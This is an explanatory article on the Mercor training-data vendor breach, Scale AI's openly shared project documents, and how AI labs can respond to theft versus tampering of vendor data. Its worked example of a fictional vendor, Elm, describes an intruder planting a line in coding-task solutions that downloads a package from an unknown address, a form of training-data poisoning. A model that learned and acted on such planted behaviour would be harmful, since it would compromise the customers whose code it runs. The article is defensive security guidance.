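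Mercor announced the end of its investigation on 25 June, three months after the intruder got in. It confirmed that the intruder had downloaded data, and offered affected workers two years of credit monitoring. In its public update, Mercor (2026) said only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraud. It also said the effect on customers' information was very limited because many customers use their own platforms. Mercor gave each customer its findings privately, so outsiders don't know which labs lost what.

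The first lawsuit alleged that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. That would be 0.8% of five million, so Mercor's description and the lawsuit's figure could both be right. But 40,000 is also more people than work for Mercor on a typical day.

### How customers and workers reacted

In early April, Wired reported that Meta had indefinitely paused its work with Mercor after the vendor was breached. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, which relays Wired's report. OpenAI has not published the result of its investigation. Anthropic did not comment publicly.

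Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed the first lawsuit over the Mercor breach on 1 April. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reports that she is seeking damages for everyone in the country whose personal information was exposed. Within about three weeks Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). In some of the complaints, workers also allege that Mercor monitored them improperly, shared their data with clients and used interview recordings to train AI without telling them clearly. Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative.

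The workers may struggle to sue as a group. ClaimsHero's *Mercor data breach claim*, a page by a law firm looking for clients, says Mercor's contracts send disputes to private arbitration, where each worker would bring a separate claim. No ruling or settlement in the class actions seems to be public.

As of early December 2026, there is also no public sign that Meta has resumed work with Mercor. In July, 茄子 reported that the pause was still in force. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, written after Mercor's June update, reports that Meta said it had ended the relationship after a security review. Mercor said in the June update that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which can be true only if Mercor was not counting Meta.

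### Three kinds of exposure

A breach can expose the passports, tax forms and recorded interviews that workers give vendors. A worker can replace a stolen passport but not a face or a voice. Besides exposing workers to identity theft, this puts the lab at risk, because someone with a surgeon's documents and an hour of video of the surgeon talking could try to pass the vendor's checks and get work on a medical project. After such a breach, the vendor should recheck its existing contributors live and stop accepting the stolen documents as proof of identity.

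Stolen training data loses some of its value. A lab that paid extra for exclusive use may find that a competitor has the same tasks. Tasks the lab was holding back as a test lose more, because a later model may train on them by accident if they appear online. The lab should replace those tests even if it never learns who has the copies.

The theft of a few pages of instructions can harm a lab the most, since these can reveal its next product and its model's weaknesses. Because Mercor worked for several competing labs, a single intruder could have learned about all of their plans. A lab can't take this information back, so it can only assume that competitors may know, and perhaps change the timing of a launch.

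### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025, Business Insider found 85 Scale AI project documents, thousands of pages in all, that anyone with the link could read. Some contained contractors' personal details. Scale AI probably used open links because they were a quick way to give instructions to thousands of freelancers.

Careless sharing is easier to stop than an intrusion because the vendor only has to change a setting, but it can be harder to investigate. Mercor could name a seven-day period for its intrusion, whereas a link might have been open for years and shared among contractors, with no useful record of who read the document.

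Business Insider also found that anyone with the link could edit some of the documents, which made it possible to damage training data without altering any examples. Suppose someone changes a rubric so that it rewards letters citing an outdated billing code. Honest contributors will follow it, their names and edit histories will be correct, and every hash will match. A lab should therefore keep its own copy of the instructions and compare it with what contributors received.

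Labs can make the same mistake with data they collect themselves, so bringing the work in-house does not remove the risk. In June 2026 Meta paused a programme that recorded its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training because sensitive data had been left exposed, according to *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026).

### Why theft and alteration need different answers

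When a thief copies a task, the lab's own version is undamaged, so retraining would achieve nothing. The lab needs to cancel stolen credentials, replace exposed tests, warn the people affected and work out what competitors could learn.

When an intruder alters a task, the lab can no longer trust the data, even if the secrets are safe. It has to find the changed examples and decide what to do about any model that learned from them. Hashes can help find the changes, but they can't reveal theft, because copying a file doesn't change it.

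A break-in that lets an intruder copy a vendor's data can also let them alter it. According to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, the malware looked for database passwords and cloud credentials, which often let their holder change files as well as read them. Mercor has said publicly that the intruder downloaded data. It has not said publicly whether it checked for alterations, though it may have told its customers.

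The Mercor breach was more likely theft than tampering. Lapsus$ makes money by threatening to publish or sell data, and planting examples would not have helped it do that. But its silence about alterations is weak evidence that there were none, because an attacker who poisoned the data would want to hide that even while publicizing the theft.

### The buyer's response, step by step

No lab seems to have published the procedure it followed after the Mercor breach, so the steps here adapt ordinary security practice to training data.

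Suppose the lab buys coding tasks from another fictional vendor, Elm, which stores them on its own servers. Elm has sent three deliveries of 400 tasks each, at $1,000 a task, and sends the lab new hashes every evening. The lab has trained on the April and May deliveries but not yet on the June one. On 8 June, Elm reports that someone broke into its systems in May.

The lab stops accepting files from the breached vendor and stops sending it anything, including new instructions. It also pauses any training run that uses the vendor's data. It moves the suspect files to isolated storage instead of deleting them, because investigators will need them.

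The lab revokes Elm's access by cancelling every password and key it has given Elm, including any that open an unreleased model, and closing sessions that are already logged in. It also removes Elm from shared tools, which are easy to forget. Mercor's projects can use Slack, Airtable and Notion, according to TechInformed, and an intruder who is still in a shared Slack channel could read the lab's discussion of the breach. If the attack came through a public package such as LiteLLM, the lab should also check whether it installed the same version.

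The lab should treat 10 to 16 May as the period of compromise. Elm noticed strange downloads on 12 May, but its records show that someone had used a stolen password on 10 May. Elm shut the intruder out on 16 May.

Mercor says its intruder got in on 24 March, but The Next Web dates the malicious LiteLLM release to 27 March. A customer who took the press date as the start of the breach would have missed three days. Mercor's letter to workers also calls LiteLLM a code-scanning tool, which better describes Trivy. This is probably a slip, but a customer should ask about it, because a break-in through Trivy could have started earlier.

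The lab has to list all the data that Elm was storing from 10 to 16 May or that arrived on those days. This includes the May delivery, which arrived on 14 May, and the June delivery, because contributors had already started 150 of its tasks by 16 May. The April delivery was on the lab's own servers by then, but the lab should still check it in case the intruder used Elm's access to reach those servers.

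**Compare hashes.** Only hashes that the lab received before 10 May are useful, since Elm could have computed later ones from altered tasks.

| | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a hash from before 10 May | 400 | 310 | 0 |
| Started after 16 May | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Need a closer look | 0 | 90 | 150 |

None of the 150 older tasks in the June delivery matches an early hash, because contributors kept editing them until the end of May.

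**Re-inspecting or excluding tasks.** The lab asks the authors and reviewers of the 90 May tasks to read the delivered versions and confirm every line. They can't rely on remembering an edit, because the intruder could have made another one afterwards. They confirm 78 tasks but find changes they don't recognise in the other 12.

Elm has a backup of those 12 tasks from 9 May. The lab confirms the backup is genuine by checking it against the hashes it already holds, then compares the two versions. In nine tasks, a formatting program had changed the spacing. In the other three, somebody had added the same line to the reference solution. That line downloads a package from an unknown address.

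The lab excludes all 150 doubtful June tasks because it now knows that the intruder planted examples, which even careful readers can miss. Replacing the tasks would cost $150,000. Having experts read them instead would cost about $45,000, at two hours each and $150 an hour, and would probably have been enough if the May changes had all been harmless. The other 250 get the normal inspection, provided Elm had secured its systems before contributors started them.

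The lab also has to decide whether to retrain the model. Three planted examples are far fewer than the 200 or more that researchers have used in successful attacks, but there is no proven safe number. The lab can give the model similar coding tasks and see whether it adds the suspicious line. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

The lab saved the model before adding the May delivery, so it can return to that version and train on the 397 remaining tasks. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 a task, this would cost about $950,000 in computing, and the lab would also have to repeat any later training. That is a lot to pay because of three examples, but the lab should retrain because this model will write and run code for customers, and the lab can't be sure it has found everything the intruder changed. If the model is already in use, the lab should immediately stop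 it from installing packages from unapproved addresses.

Without the early hashes, the lab would have had to treat all 400 May tasks as suspect, and it couldn't have checked whether Elm's backup was genuine.

### What the breach cost Mercor

Mercor kept growing after losing Meta. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue grew by about half between June and the end of October. On 10 November, Foody announced, without mentioning the breach, that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its valuation was $10 billion in October 2025 (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Nvidia, one of the new investors, also uses Mercor's data to develop its open models, as The Information reported in August in *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*.

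The commercial penalty for Mercor looks small. Few vendors can find thousands of specialists quickly, and switching takes time. Some labs may also have learned from Mercor's private findings that they had lost very little. However, Mercor might have grown even faster without the breach. Nobody outside Mercor and Meta knows how much Meta had been spending, and other customers may have won lower prices or stricter terms.

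The lawsuits could add to Mercor's costs, but probably not by enough to change this assessment. California law lets residents claim roughly $100 to $800 each when a company's poor security leads to the theft of certain personal data. If all 40,000 people in the Gill lawsuit lived in California and won, the total would be $4 million to $32 million. At its June rate, Mercor would make $32 million after direct costs in less than three weeks, though other claims could cost more.

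Scale's customers reacted much more strongly to Meta's investment than Mercor's did to its breach. This may be because a breach looks like a past problem that the vendor can fix, while a competitor's stake is a lasting conflict of interest. Scale's losses don't show how much business a vendor loses by sharing documents carelessly, though. Google was already planning to leave, and *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported OpenAI's departure before Business Insider published its findings about the open documents.

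A lab therefore can't count on the fear of losing customers to make vendors careful, and its contracts should specify how much of the cost of a breach the vendor must pay. In the Elm example, replacing the 150 tasks and retraining the model would cost about $1.1 million, nearly as much as the $1.2 million the lab paid for all three deliveries. If the contract capped Elm's liability at the price of one delivery, the lab would have to pay the remaining $700,000 or so.
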